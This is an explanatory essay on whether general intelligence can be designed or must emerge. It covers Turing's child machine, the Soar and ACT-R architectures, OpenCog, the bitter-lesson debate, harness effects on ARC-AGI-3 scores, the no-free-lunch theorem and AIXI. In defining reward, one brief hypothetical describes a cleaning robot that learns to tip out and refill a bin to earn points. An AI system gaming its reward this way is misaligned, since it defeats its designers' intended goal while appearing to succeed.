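# Can General Intelligence Be Designed, or Must It Emerge from an Environment?

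## What it means to design intelligence or let it emerge

General intelligence is the ability to learn and carry out a wide range of tasks, including tasks for which nobody prepared the learner. Humans have it, at least to a degree, and AI researchers have tried for more than seventy years to build machines that do too. They disagree about where such a mind could come from. One camp holds that people can design it by working out the structure of a general mind and writing it down. The other holds that it must emerge, meaning that its structure, goals and values have to come from learning, self-modification or selection in an environment.

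A feature of a system is *specified* if a designer wrote it in before the system met its environment. It is *emergent* if learning or selection produced it and no designer wrote it in. "Emergent" is also used more loosely, for anything that many simple units following local rules can do together but no single unit can do alone. *The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence* (2026) traces the word to Lewes in 1875 and describes an interdisciplinary consensus that intelligence is emergent in this looser sense. That may well be true, but it doesn't settle whether intelligence can be designed. No single transistor in a pocket calculator can add, yet engineers designed every step of how the calculator adds.

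### Turing's child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) considered how to program a computer to converse so well that a questioner could not reliably tell it from a person. He guessed that this would take about 10⁹ binary digits of storage, and he estimated that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people would need about fifty years (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹), even "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket", so he looked for a quicker way.

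Turing observed that an adult mind results from its initial state at birth, its education, and its other experience. He therefore proposed to program something like a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, leaving little to program. Teaching would rely partly on punishments and rewards. Events shortly before a punishment signal would become less likely to recur, and events that led up to a reward signal would become more likely to recur. Because a pupil taught only by these signals receives no more information than the number of signals, Turing also wanted the teacher to be able to give orders in a symbolic language.

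Turing did not expect to get the child machine right at the first attempt. The experimenter would build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this with evolution, with the child's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. His proposal mixes design, learning and selection. He also left open whether to keep the child as simple as possible or build in a complete system of logical inference from the start.

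Turing also raised a puzzle about his own idea. If fixed rules determine everything the machine does, how can learning change its rules? He answered that learning changes only lesser rules, which hold temporarily, while the rules that govern those changes stay fixed. He suggested the Constitution of the United States as a parallel.

### The basic terms

Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competencies in any domain of tasks, given enough time and information, and emphasizes how efficiently a system picks up skills. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, quote an older definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that includes learning to solve problems that systems "didn't know about at the time of their creation". A ten-year-old who learns chess, long division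 and cycling in one summer meets this requirement, but a chess program that beats every human and can do nothing else does not. Some researchers doubt that any mind is general in the full sense, but the everyday sense is enough to state the question.

The *environment* is everything outside the system that supplies its data, tasks and feedback, including other agents and human text. A language model's environment is mostly writing. A *learning rule*, such as Turing's scheme of rewards and punishments, is the procedure that changes a system in response to data or feedback.

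*Inductive bias* means the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, illustrates it with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people continue with 10. But the formula 2n + (4/3)(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4) also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four terms, because the long product is zero at each of them, and its fifth term is 42. Replacing 4/3 with a different number can make the fifth term anything. Since all these formulas fit the data equally well, a learner that answers 10 must already have a preference for straight lines, which somebody or something had to put there.

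People often confuse three further terms. A *reward* is a numerical signal that a learning system is trained to increase, such as one point for each piece of litter that a cleaning robot drops in a bin. A *goal* is a particular state that a system acts to bring about, such as a certain room being free of litter. A *value* is a lasting preference that a system uses to rank outcomes and choose among goals. A robot that prefers not to bump into people, for example, might leave a crowded room until later. Choosing the reward does not determine which goals or values the system will have. The robot might learn to clean rooms, or it might learn to tip out the bin and refill it, since that also earns points.

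In *metacognition*, a system monitors and controls its own thinking and learning. A student uses it when she notices that she has not understood a page and rereads it more slowly.

### Five things a designer can specify

Research on artificial neural networks (programs made of many simple connected units, whose connection strengths change during training) already has a list of design choices. *Beyond the reducing valve*, a 2026 paper on modelling altered states of mind, describes a research programme that varies networks along four dimensions: objective function, architecture, learning rule and training data. Older work in artificial intelligence put most of its effort into something missing from that list, the knowledge that a system starts with. Adding it gives five things:

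- knowledge: the facts, rules and skills present at the start;
- internal structure: the memories, processes and connections;
- the learning rule;
- the objective: whatever the system tries to achieve or the learning rule works to improve, such as the accuracy of predictions or the total reward;
- the training environment: the data, tasks, opponents and teachers.

The table places four cases on this list.

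| | Rule-based architecture | Large language model | Go program that learns by self-play | Animal species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Mostly hand-written | Learned from text | Rules of Go hand-written, skill learned | Partly innate, partly learned |
| Internal structure | Hand-written | Layout hand-written, connection strengths learned | Layout hand-written, connection strengths learned | Grows by wiring rules in the genome |
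| Learning rule | Hand-written | Hand-written | Hand-written | Evolved |
| Objective | Goals supplied by the programmer | Predict the next word, with further training afterwards | Win the game | None written; some animals leave more offspring |
| Training environment | Small, chosen by the programmer | Human writing, selected by the developer | Games against itself | The natural world, other animals included |

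A rule-based system such as Soar belongs to the tradition of *cognitive architectures*, which are fixed sets of memories, processes and connections meant to support all of a mind's abilities. In *Thoughts on Architecture*, Rosenbloom (2023) describes a system as architecture + variations, and compares the architecture to a building and the variations to its furniture. In a mind, the variations are knowledge and skills. Programmers write the architecture by hand, but they also write much of the knowledge and skills. In *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories*, Rosenbloom (2025) takes this as a sign that these systems do not learn well enough. They do learn something, so even the most heavily designed of the four cases is not entirely designed.

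In a large language model, by contrast, the designers specify which units connect to which, and training sets the strengths of those connections, which may number in the trillions. The designers also choose the training text, though the people who wrote it were not designing a mind. The trained model usually runs inside a *harness*, hand-written software that manages its memory, tools and steps. Burnell and colleagues point out that the intelligence people attribute to a model depends on its harness, so some of the measured ability comes from design.

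The Go program learns by reinforcement, meaning that it acts, receives a reward and adjusts. Its designers supply the game, the definition of a win, the network's layout and the learning rule, but no human advice on how to play. The program plays against itself, so its opponent improves whenever it does, and the designers don't have to write a series of progressively stronger opponents.

Animal species have no designer, so the comparison is looser here. Zador describes two nested processes, an outer loop of evolution across generations and an inner loop of learning within one life. The outer loop explains why deer mice reared by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. But the genome cannot specify every connection in advance, at least in a large brain. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections. Specifying the target of one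 connection takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so a full list would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters, which at two bits each hold about 6 × 10⁹ bits, several hundred thousand times too few. The genome can carry rules for growing a brain, but experience has to supply much of the rest. Young rats, for example, form a map of space the first time they explore outside the nest, and its contents depend on where they go.

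The species comes closest of the four cases to pure emergence, but selection did not produce its own starting conditions. It required things that copy themselves with variations, in a world regular enough for some variations to do better than others. In all three artificial cases, people wrote the learning rule.

### Four positions

The disagreement comes down to four claims about how far a designer can get:

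(a) A designer can write down the structure of a general mind.

(b) A designer can write down only a learner, and the rest has to come from learning.

(c) The learner, its goals and its values must themselves come from self-modification or selection.

(d) No algorithm of any kind suffices.

Rosenbloom's work on architectures belongs with (a). So, more abstractly, does *An Axiomatic Approach to General Intelligence* (2026), which argues that nobody can deliberately engineer general intelligence without defining it, and proposes a set of necessary conditions. Those conditions don't amount to a full design, and even in that framework some of the system's internal symbols form by self-organisation. Position (a) would look weaker if systems stayed narrow as designers added more hand-written parts, while systems with less hand-written structure grew broader. In *AI-GAs* (2019), Clune expects a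 similar difficulty. He lists dozens of building blocks that a general mind might need and notes that a block that works well with some of them may fail with the rest. The notable attempts he knew of had combined about six to thirteen blocks. This is a reason to expect the work to be very hard, but a proof that no finite design could cover the required range of tasks would be much stronger evidence against (a).

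*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) states a strong form of (b), that researchers should build in only the methods for finding knowledge and leave out the knowledge they have found. Evidence against this would be a mental function that learners fail to acquire however long they train, but that works once a programmer writes it in. *Where Cognition Lives* (Arrabal-Campos, Montoya and Alcayde, 2026) looked for such functions in a small system that has to decide, among other things, what deserves its effort. Training captured none of the available benefit from that decision, while a hand-written allocator captured all of it. The finding is limited, though, because the experimenters made each item's value unrelated to its content, which may have left a learner with very little to learn from.

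Position (b) could also fail if hand-written learning rules stalled and rules discovered by search went further, which is the hope behind (c). Clune proposes algorithms that would automatically discover the architecture, the learning algorithm and the training environments. He does not quite hold (c), because he thinks this approach is more likely to reach general intelligence first but accepts that hand design could get there before it. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) goes further and leaves every cognitive function to evolve in an artificial ecology, though the functions it lists are only predictions so far. In *Evolving Cognitive Architectures* (2026), development starts from built-in reflexes, which a designer still has to write.

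Because (c) contains the word "must", a single generally intelligent system whose learning rule and objective people wrote by hand would refute it. Large language models are the obvious candidates. A defender of (c) has to reply that these models' ability is not general, or that any goals and values they have are not the kind a general mind needs.

Position (d) is easy to confuse with milder claims. Bakshi argues that general intelligence is not a property of computational architecture alone, and that neither a single architectural advance nor further scaling can produce it, but he does not rule out every algorithm, as (d) does. Any program that met the definition would refute (d), whether a person wrote it or selection produced it. Past failures to build such a program cannot establish (d), so its defenders need an argument from principle.

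Turing examined one candidate, a set of rules of conduct for every circumstance. He accepted that nobody can write one. For example, a rule may tell drivers to stop at red and go at green, but not what to do if both lights show at once. He denied that this proves people are not machines. He distinguished the rules of conduct a person follows from the laws of nature that govern a body, and the lack of a complete set of rules is no evidence that such laws are lacking. The traffic light example is a problem for (a) if its defenders use "structure" to mean a list of rules for what to do.

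### "Must emerge" and "has so far emerged more cheaply"

If general intelligence must emerge, then no designer could write it down, whatever the time, money and skill available. Many of the best-known arguments support only the much weaker claim that emergence has so far taken fewer resources than design. Turing, for example, argued against programming an adult mind because he estimated that it would take sixty people fifty years, which is discouraging but does not make the task impossible.

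Sutton's argument is similar. He writes that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built systems around human knowledge, and more general methods that used far more computation later outperformed these systems. He attributes this to the falling price of computation, and grants that if computation had stayed scarce, human knowledge would have been one of the only ways to improve performance. Clune adds that evolution is the only approach known to work, since it produced the human mind. This shows that selection can produce intelligence, but not whether another approach could.

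Zador's arithmetic comes close to proving that a genome cannot specify every connection in a human brain. But that limit comes from the genome's storage capacity, and an engineer can add more storage.

Taken literally, "must emerge" is false of any digital system that learns. Once training has finished, the network is a finite list of numbers, and anyone with the file can load it into a new machine that has never learned anything. Advocates of emergence need to show that nobody could have found those numbers without a process of learning or selection. Sutton comes nearest to this when he calls the contents of minds irredeemably complex. If their complexity is endless, no team of programmers will ever finish writing them out. But his evidence is the same history of chess, Go, speech and vision, which shows only what worked better as computation became cheaper.

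## Designed cognitive architectures and what they achieved

Cognitive architectures are the longest-running attempt to write down the structure of a general mind. Allen Newell, a computer scientist and psychologist, argued for them in his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition*. Psychologists had separate theories of how people memorise lists, solve puzzles and read words, but no account of how one mind does all three. Newell proposed that a single fixed set of mechanisms produces all intelligent behaviour, and that only the knowledge differs from task to task. On this view, a person uses the same memory systems and makes decisions in the same way when playing chess as when baking bread.

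Newell was already building such a system. In *Soar*, Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1987) describe their aim as an underlying structure that would let a system perform the full range of cognitive tasks. Researchers still use Soar, as well as ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed to model human thought. The Soar manual separates the architecture, which all users share, from the program, which holds the knowledge for a task. The architecture cannot solve any problem without a program. So the case for design requires that somebody can write down the fixed mechanisms and that the system can get its knowledge, either from programmers or from its own learning.

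### How Soar decides and learns

Soar keeps a description of the current situation in working memory and stores its skills as if-then rules. The rules propose, compare and carry out *operators*, which are possible steps such as moving a block, adding two numbers or driving forward. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, describes a cycle that takes about a twentieth of a second or less:

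1. Input: new perceptions and retrieved memories enter working memory.
2. Proposal: rules that match the situation propose operators.
3. Evaluation: other rules add preferences, for example that one operator is better than another or that Soar should reject one.
4. Selection: a fixed procedure uses the preferences to pick one operator.
5. Application: rules for that operator change working memory or create a command for the motors.
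6. Output: the commands go to the motors, and the cycle starts again.

When its rules don't supply enough knowledge to continue, Soar reaches an *impasse*. It may have no operator to choose from, several operators with no way to choose between them, or an operator it doesn't know how to carry out. Soar then opens a *substate*, a separate workspace where the same cycle runs to find the missing knowledge. If the substate reaches an impasse too, Soar opens another substate beneath it.

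The manual's standard example has three blocks, A, B and C, on a table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Each block could go on top of either of the other two, so the rules propose six operators. The manual's program includes a preference that lets Soar pick one at random. Without that preference, Soar has no basis for choosing among the six and reaches an impasse.

Suppose the programmer has put the goal into working memory and written one rule for substates: if simulating a move puts a block in its final position, and everything beneath it is also in its final position, mark that move as best. Soar simulates the six moves one at a time. C is already in its final position, so moving B onto C puts B in its final position. No other move does this for any block. The rule marks "move B onto C" as best, which resolves the impasse, and Soar discards the substate.

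A learning process called *chunking* also turns the result into a new rule. It traces back through the rules that fired in the substate and collects the facts in the original state on which the result depended. Where A was, for example, made no difference, so chunking leaves it out. Replacing the particular blocks with variables gives roughly this rule:

> If the goal has x on y and y on the table, and y is on the table now, and a proposed operator would move x onto y, then that operator is best.

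The next time this choice comes up, the new rule fires during evaluation and prevents an impasse, even with different blocks. But the rule doesn't help with the next move in the same tower. A now has to go on B, and B is on C instead of on the table, so Soar reaches another impasse and learns another rule. A taller tower would require yet another. The programmer could avoid this by adding a rule that marks, in the original state, every block already in its final position, and by using those marks in the substate. Chunking stops tracing when it reaches a fact in the original state, so the learned condition would be "y is in its final position", which works at any height. How widely Soar generalises therefore depends partly on the concepts the programmer supplies.

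### How ACT-R remembers and chooses

ACT-R has a similar cycle but tighter limits, since its main purpose is to model how people think. It selects one rule at a time, and its working memory consists of a few *buffers* that each hold one item. Laird (2022) notes in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* that these limits force ACT-R to keep moving intermediate results in and out of long-term memory.

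Each item in long-term memory has an *activation*, which determines how easily ACT-R can retrieve it. One part of this, the base-level activation, depends on how often and how recently the system has used the item:

B = ln(t₁⁻ᵈ + t₂⁻ᵈ + … + tₙ⁻ᵈ)

Here t₁ to tₙ are the numbers of seconds since each use, and d is a decay rate, usually 0.5. The total activation also includes the context:

A = B + W₁S₁ + W₂S₂ + … + noise

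Each W is the amount of attention on something currently in the buffers, and each S is the strength of its association with the item. Among the items that match a request, ACT-R retrieves the one with the highest total, if that total is above a threshold.

Soar also uses a version of this scheme, which Laird illustrates with the two meanings of "bank". Suppose a system used the financial meaning 4, 25 and 100 seconds ago. The three terms are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, so B = ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22. It used the riverside meaning only once, 100 seconds ago, so B = ln 0.1 ≈ −2.30. With no context and no noise, the system retrieves the financial meaning. But if it is reading about a canoe trip, "river" may be in a buffer with W = 1 and S = 2.5. This raises the riverside meaning's activation to about 0.20, so the system retrieves that meaning instead.

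A different number, *utility*, helps ACT-R choose between rules. When a reward arrives, ACT-R updates every rule that has fired since the last reward:

new U = old U + α(R − old U)

R is the reward minus the number of seconds between the rule's firing and the reward, and α is a learning rate, often 0.2. If a rule with a utility of 5 fires two seconds before a reward of 12, then R is 10 and the utility rises to 5 + 0.2 × (10 − 5) = 6. Repeating the experience would raise it to 6.8, then 7.44, and so on towards 10.

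Experience can change what ACT-R remembers and does, but people chose the equations. Learning cannot alter the modules or their connections in either architecture. Laird explains that the system's rules also cannot read or directly change the activation and utility numbers.

### The Common Model and the brain

Soar and ACT-R began with different purposes but turned out to have a lot in common, and Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom based the Common Model of Cognition on that overlap in 2017. The model has five components: perception, action, working memory, procedural memory (skills) and declarative memory (facts and experiences). Nearly all communication between them passes through working memory. Planning, language and metacognition have to arise from long sequences of simple cycles, since the model has no separate modules for them.

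If human minds work like this, brain scans should show a similar arrangement. *Increased Basal Ganglia Modulatory Effective Connectivity Observed in Resting-State fMRI* gives the mapping researchers use. For example, working memory corresponds to the prefrontal cortex, procedural memory to the basal ganglia, and long-term memory to the hippocampus and nearby areas.

The main test of the Common Model used functional MRI recordings of 200 people doing seven tasks from a broad range of cognitive domains. The recordings came from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans. Researchers translated the model into predictions about which brain regions influence which others, and compared it with six alternatives. Three were hierarchical, passing information along a chain of regions, and three had a central hub. The researchers used a statistical method called dynamic causal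 modelling to estimate how well each model explained the recordings, and the Common Model did best.

Sibert, Hake and Stocco ran a similar comparison on scans of people at rest, and the Common Model again performed best against six alternatives. But such a comparison can only find the best of the candidates that researchers include. Hake, Sibert and Stocco (2021), in *Inferring a cognitive architecture from multi-task neuroimaging data*, therefore inferred the connections from the task data by checking whether earlier activity in one region helped to predict later activity in another. The resulting network shared many connections with the Common Model. This is a useful check on the method but not on the sample, because the study reused the same task recordings.

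According to *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025), ACT-R models also predict the relative timing and size of a brain region's responses under different conditions, once researchers have fitted the general shape of that region's response.

These results are good evidence that the Common Model is a reasonable rough map of the brain, but such a map is much less detailed than a design. An engineer could know that the prefrontal cortex exchanges information with the basal ganglia without knowing what to put in either. The scans also don't show how the arrangement arose, which in humans was through evolution.

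### What the architectures could do

Laird reports that Soar agents have run on more than 20 real-world robots, in video games and in detailed simulations, some for 30 days without interruption. Agents have held millions of rules, facts and episodes in memory, and in some cases tens of millions, while still reacting in real time. One agent, Rosie, learns games and procedures from an instructor's explanations in a restricted form of English. The same set of mechanisms supported this wide range of tasks, but in different agents, and programmers gave each agent much of the knowledge for its own tasks.

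Laird also rated Soar on fifteen abilities that he considers important for human-like agents. He gave it full passes on eight, including real-time behaviour, symbolic reasoning and reasoning about the past and future. He gave it partial passes on language, learning from experience, acting within a social community, metacognition and emotion. Soar failed on the remaining two, a sense of self and common-sense knowledge. Laird, who has worked on Soar for 40 years, suggests that even some of the passes may be too generous, because researchers tend to take success on several tasks as proof that a capability will work on every task. He adds that "it feels like there are essential elements that are still missing".

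Much of what is missing is knowledge that nobody has written down. Rosie cannot process unrestricted language, and it cannot learn new tasks without the procedures and facts that its programmers included. Chunking can't supply this knowledge, because it only makes rules from knowledge that has already reached a substate. Soar also lacks a large store of common sense, and Laird is unsure whether writing one would be enough. Soar's memories may be unsuited to holding such knowledge, or its learning mechanisms may be too weak to acquire it.

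Reinforcement learning also requires some hand-written knowledge. In both Soar and ACT-R, rules can compute the reward, which is convenient, but a new kind of task can require new reward rules. The AI researcher Kristinn Thórisson has made a general argument against building minds by hand, based on difficulties like these.

### OpenCog

One response to missing abilities is to add more to the design. OpenCog is probably the most ambitious attempt. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", launched it as an open-source project in 2008, aiming to produce a complete design for a human-level mind.

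OpenCog's parts share one memory, the Atomspace, a network whose nodes and links can represent concepts, relations and procedures. The nodes and links also carry numbers for how likely and how important they are. Several processes work on the network. One combines logic with probability to draw uncertain conclusions. Another develops small programs by varying them and keeping the best. A third allocates processing time by moving units of importance around the network.

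Goertzel mainly hopes for what he calls *cognitive synergy*, where each process helps the others when they get stuck. For example, when a reasoner faces too many possible inferences, the importance numbers could narrow them down, and an evolved program could supply a useful pattern to reason about. Goertzel and his colleagues later redesigned the system as OpenCog Hyperon, which can store programs in the same network as other knowledge, so it can inspect and rewrite them. This makes its design less fixed.

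Neither version has produced a general intelligence. It is also hard to tell how close they are, because synergy depends on the whole combination, and testing components separately reveals little about it. Clune's concern about combining building blocks applies here, since six components have 15 pairs that need to work together, and thirteen have 78. This makes the project difficult, but it doesn't show that it will fail.

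### The bitter lesson and Brooks's reply

In "The Bitter Lesson," Sutton argues from history for general methods over hand-written knowledge. He says built-in knowledge is tempting because it always helps at first, but that the system later stops improving and the knowledge may even get in the way.

His chess example is from 1997, when a program based on deep search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Go followed about twenty years later, with programs that combined search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods won a competition in the 1970s against systems with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, learned features have replaced the programs researchers used to write to look for edges or simple shapes.

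Sutton's four examples are all particular skills, so they don't directly show what a general mind needs. He objects mainly to built-in knowledge of a domain, and Soar's decision cycle contains no knowledge of chess or speech. He wants people to build in "meta-methods" that can find knowledge, and chunking is arguably one. So his argument counts more against the hand-written programs that run on Soar than against Soar itself. But he also warns against building in "how we think we think", which counts against an architecture modelled on human thought.

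Six days after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that successful learning systems contain plenty of human design. Convolutional networks, one of Sutton's own examples, have a built-in assumption that an object can appear anywhere in an image. Brooks thought that making a network learn this would take many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the network's layout and training regime, assemble and label the data, and design special chips. In his view, it is sleight of hand to say that these systems succeed without human knowledge, because the human work has only moved elsewhere. He wanted researchers to count everything a system requires, including energy. A self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with about 20 for a human brain.

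Later work in vision gives some support to both Sutton and Brooks. Vision transformers, introduced in 2020, cut an image into patches and have to learn much of what convolution builds in. They matched or beat convolutional networks, as Sutton would expect, but only when trained on a great many images, as Brooks would expect. People also designed the transformer. Sutton never claimed that learners design themselves, so his disagreement with Brooks is about which human contributions will still matter as computation gets cheaper.

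### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 is a more recent test of how much hand-written structure matters. It consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out each game's rules and goal. They score higher the fewer actions they need. Humans can solve all the games. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

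The Standard harness is a minimal interface that works the same way for every company's models. It supplies all the information needed to solve a game, and the model selects which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the earlier part of long conversations (OpenAI calls this *compaction*).

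OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why this might matter. When OpenAI tested an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the official harness kept the model's past moves and brief notes but discarded its private reasoning after every action. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. So the model had to work out much of the game again at every turn.

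ARC Prize ran Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, with these scores and approximate costs:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

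The two headline scores come from different effort levels. When both use maximum effort, the gap is about 36 points. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness.

This is strong evidence that hand-written decisions about memory can greatly change how well a model performs. They can also save computation. Across the games and effort levels where both harnesses led to a solution, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes). Soar's designers dealt with a similar problem by making working memory persist between decisions. A Soar agent that lost its intermediate results after every move would also do badly.

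But the extra features manage memory and contain no rules for the games, so the model still has to work out how to play. The choice of model also matters a lot. With the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. Many reports compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, but as TNW notes, that comparison changes both the model and the harness. Keeping a model's reasoning helps more if the reasoning is good. Sol also improved when OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, but only from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

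The harness gap may overstate or understate the value of design in general. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the Standard harness puts them in unfamiliar conditions. Some of the gap may come from this mismatch, and a model trained differently might lose less. But Astra's Provider Adapter scores are so close to 100% that the benchmark may be too easy to show the full benefit.

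In its notes, Astra invented a compact notation for the positions of objects, the rules of each game and its own plans. ARC Prize describes these notes as a symbolic world model, meaning an internal representation that predicts how the environment responds to actions. In another harness, where Astra could run code, it wrote its own tools. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find a route. It then added programs for combat and moving patrols, and one that compared its predictions with what happened.

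In Soar, programmers usually write the state descriptions, the operators and much of the knowledge used for planning. Astra produced similar structures while playing the games. Symbolic structures may therefore be useful to a general mind even if no designer specifies them in advance. The evidence is narrow, though, because the games have fixed goals and deterministic rules. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

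### Combining language models with Soar

Some researchers now use language models to supply knowledge that Soar's programmers would otherwise have to write. In *NL2GenSym* (2025), language models turn ordinary-language descriptions of problems into Soar rules. One such problem is the water jug problem, which involves measuring out an amount of water with jugs of fixed sizes. *CogRec* (2025) describes a recommendation system that queries a language model when Soar reaches an impasse. Chunking then turns the answer into a permanent rule, so the system can handle similar cases without querying the model again.

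Advice from a language model could help with Soar's lack of common sense, but chunking can turn bad advice into a bad rule that fires automatically from then on. This can happen because, as Laird explains, chunking aims to produce rules that are correct relative to the reasoning in the substate. Chunking also requires the decisions in a substate to be deterministic, while a language model may answer the same question differently each time. A system like this needs a way to check new rules and remove the bad ones.

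*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) traces the mechanisms of language agents, which are language models that take actions through software, back to architectures such as ACT-R and Soar. In these agents, people typically write the control loop and the memory system, and training supplies most of the knowledge that programmers previously had to write. This resembles Newell's division between fixed mechanisms and added knowledge.

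## Mathematical limits on specifying a general learner

The history of Soar and OpenCog shows how hard it is to design a general mind, but it can't show that a better design would fail, as a mathematical proof could. Several theorems limit what a learner can do, however it was produced, and some researchers cite them as evidence that nobody can build a general learner.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

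David Wolpert published the best-known of these results, the no-free-lunch theorem for learning from examples, in 1996. It concerns a learner that sees the correct labels for some inputs and has to guess the rest. Averaged over all possible ways of labelling the inputs, every learner does no better or worse than random guessing on the labels it hasn't seen.

A small example shows why. Suppose there are three mushrooms, A, B and C, and each is either edible (yes) or not (no). That allows 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible labellings. A learner sees the labels of A and B and guesses the label of C. The table compares a learner that always guesses the same label as B with one that always guesses the opposite.

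| A | B | C | Guesses same as B | Guesses opposite of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| yes | yes | no | wrong | right |
| yes | no | yes | wrong | right |
| yes | no | no | right | wrong |
| no | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| no | yes | no | wrong | right |
| no | no | yes | wrong | right |
| no | no | no | right | wrong |

Both learners are right in four of the eight cases, and no learner can do better or worse. Once a learner has seen the labels of A and B, two labellings still fit. They differ on C, so any guess about C is right for exactly one of them. This holds for each of the four ways to label A and B.

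*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a version of the theorem for any number of labels. With k possible labels, every learner mislabels (k − 1)/k of the unseen inputs on average. For handwritten digits, which have ten possible labels, that would mean a 90% error rate on new examples, however many examples the learner had trained on. The theorem counts only unseen inputs because a score that included training inputs would partly measure how well the learner reproduces its training data, as Wolpert (2020) explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*

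The proof depends on the assumption that all labellings are equally likely, which means the labels of A and B carry no information about C. Lattimore and Hutter point out an odd consequence of this assumption, which is that after a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow would be just as likely as a blue one.

Real data has patterns. One way to measure them is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string of bits. A very short program can print a million 1s, but printing a record of a million coin tosses probably takes a program about a million bits long. Nearly all strings are like the coin tosses. At most about one in a million has a program at least 21 bits shorter than the string. So if all labellings were equally likely, there would almost certainly be nothing to learn.

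Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, showed that real datasets differ from random ones. They used trained networks to compress the labels in a range of datasets, which would be nearly impossible with random labels. They also turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images whose pixels had no spatial meaning. Convolutional networks, though designed for real images, still learned to predict the labels well.

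The same researchers tested untrained GPT-2 language models, whose connection strengths were random. Even these models produced simple, repetitive sequences far more often than complicated ones. This preference existed before the models saw any training data, so it came from the network's layout and the way its designers set the starting values, whether or not they intended it.

But a preference for simplicity doesn't guarantee success. Lattimore and Hutter describe a task with the sixteen binary strings from 0000 to 1111, where the correct label is the string's first digit. If a learner sees only the first eight strings, all labeled 0, the simplest rule is "always 0", which mislabels the other eight. A learner given a random selection of the strings would probably find the right rule. A learner therefore needs suitable examples from its environment as well as a suitable bias.

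### AIXI

If a preference for simplicity suits so many problems, perhaps a designer can write down the best possible learner of this kind. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to do so in 2000 with AIXI, an ideal agent that acts, observes the results and receives rewards. At step k, it chooses the action

aₖ = argmax[aₖ] Σ[oₖrₖ] … max[aₘ] Σ[oₘrₘ] (rₖ + … + rₘ) Σ[q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ] 2^(−ℓ(q))

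The square brackets show what each maximum or sum ranges over. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- U is a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. Each q is a program that simulates a possible environment: it takes in actions a and puts out observations o and rewards r. The sum only includes programs that reproduce everything that has happened so far.
- ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits, and 2^(−ℓ(q)) is its weight. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 13-bit program has a weight of 1/8,192, so the shorter one counts eight times as much.
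- rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward from now until the last step, m.
- The alternating sums and maximums are a plan. AIXI averages over what the environment might do after each action, and assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step.

Suppose one step remains, and only two programs, of 10 and 13 bits, fit the past. In the shorter program, going left earns 1 and going right earns nothing. In the longer one, going right earns 5 and going left earns nothing. The expected reward is 8/9 × 1 ≈ 0.89 for going left and 1/9 × 5 ≈ 0.56 for going right, so AIXI goes left. If going right earned 10 instead of 5, its expected reward would be about 1.11, and AIXI would go right.

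No computer can run AIXI exactly. One reason, as *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) notes, is that there are infinitely many possible environments to check. A deeper reason is that some programs run forever without producing the next output, and Turing proved that no general method can identify them all. A short program that has produced nothing after a billion steps might still produce an output later that changes which action is best.

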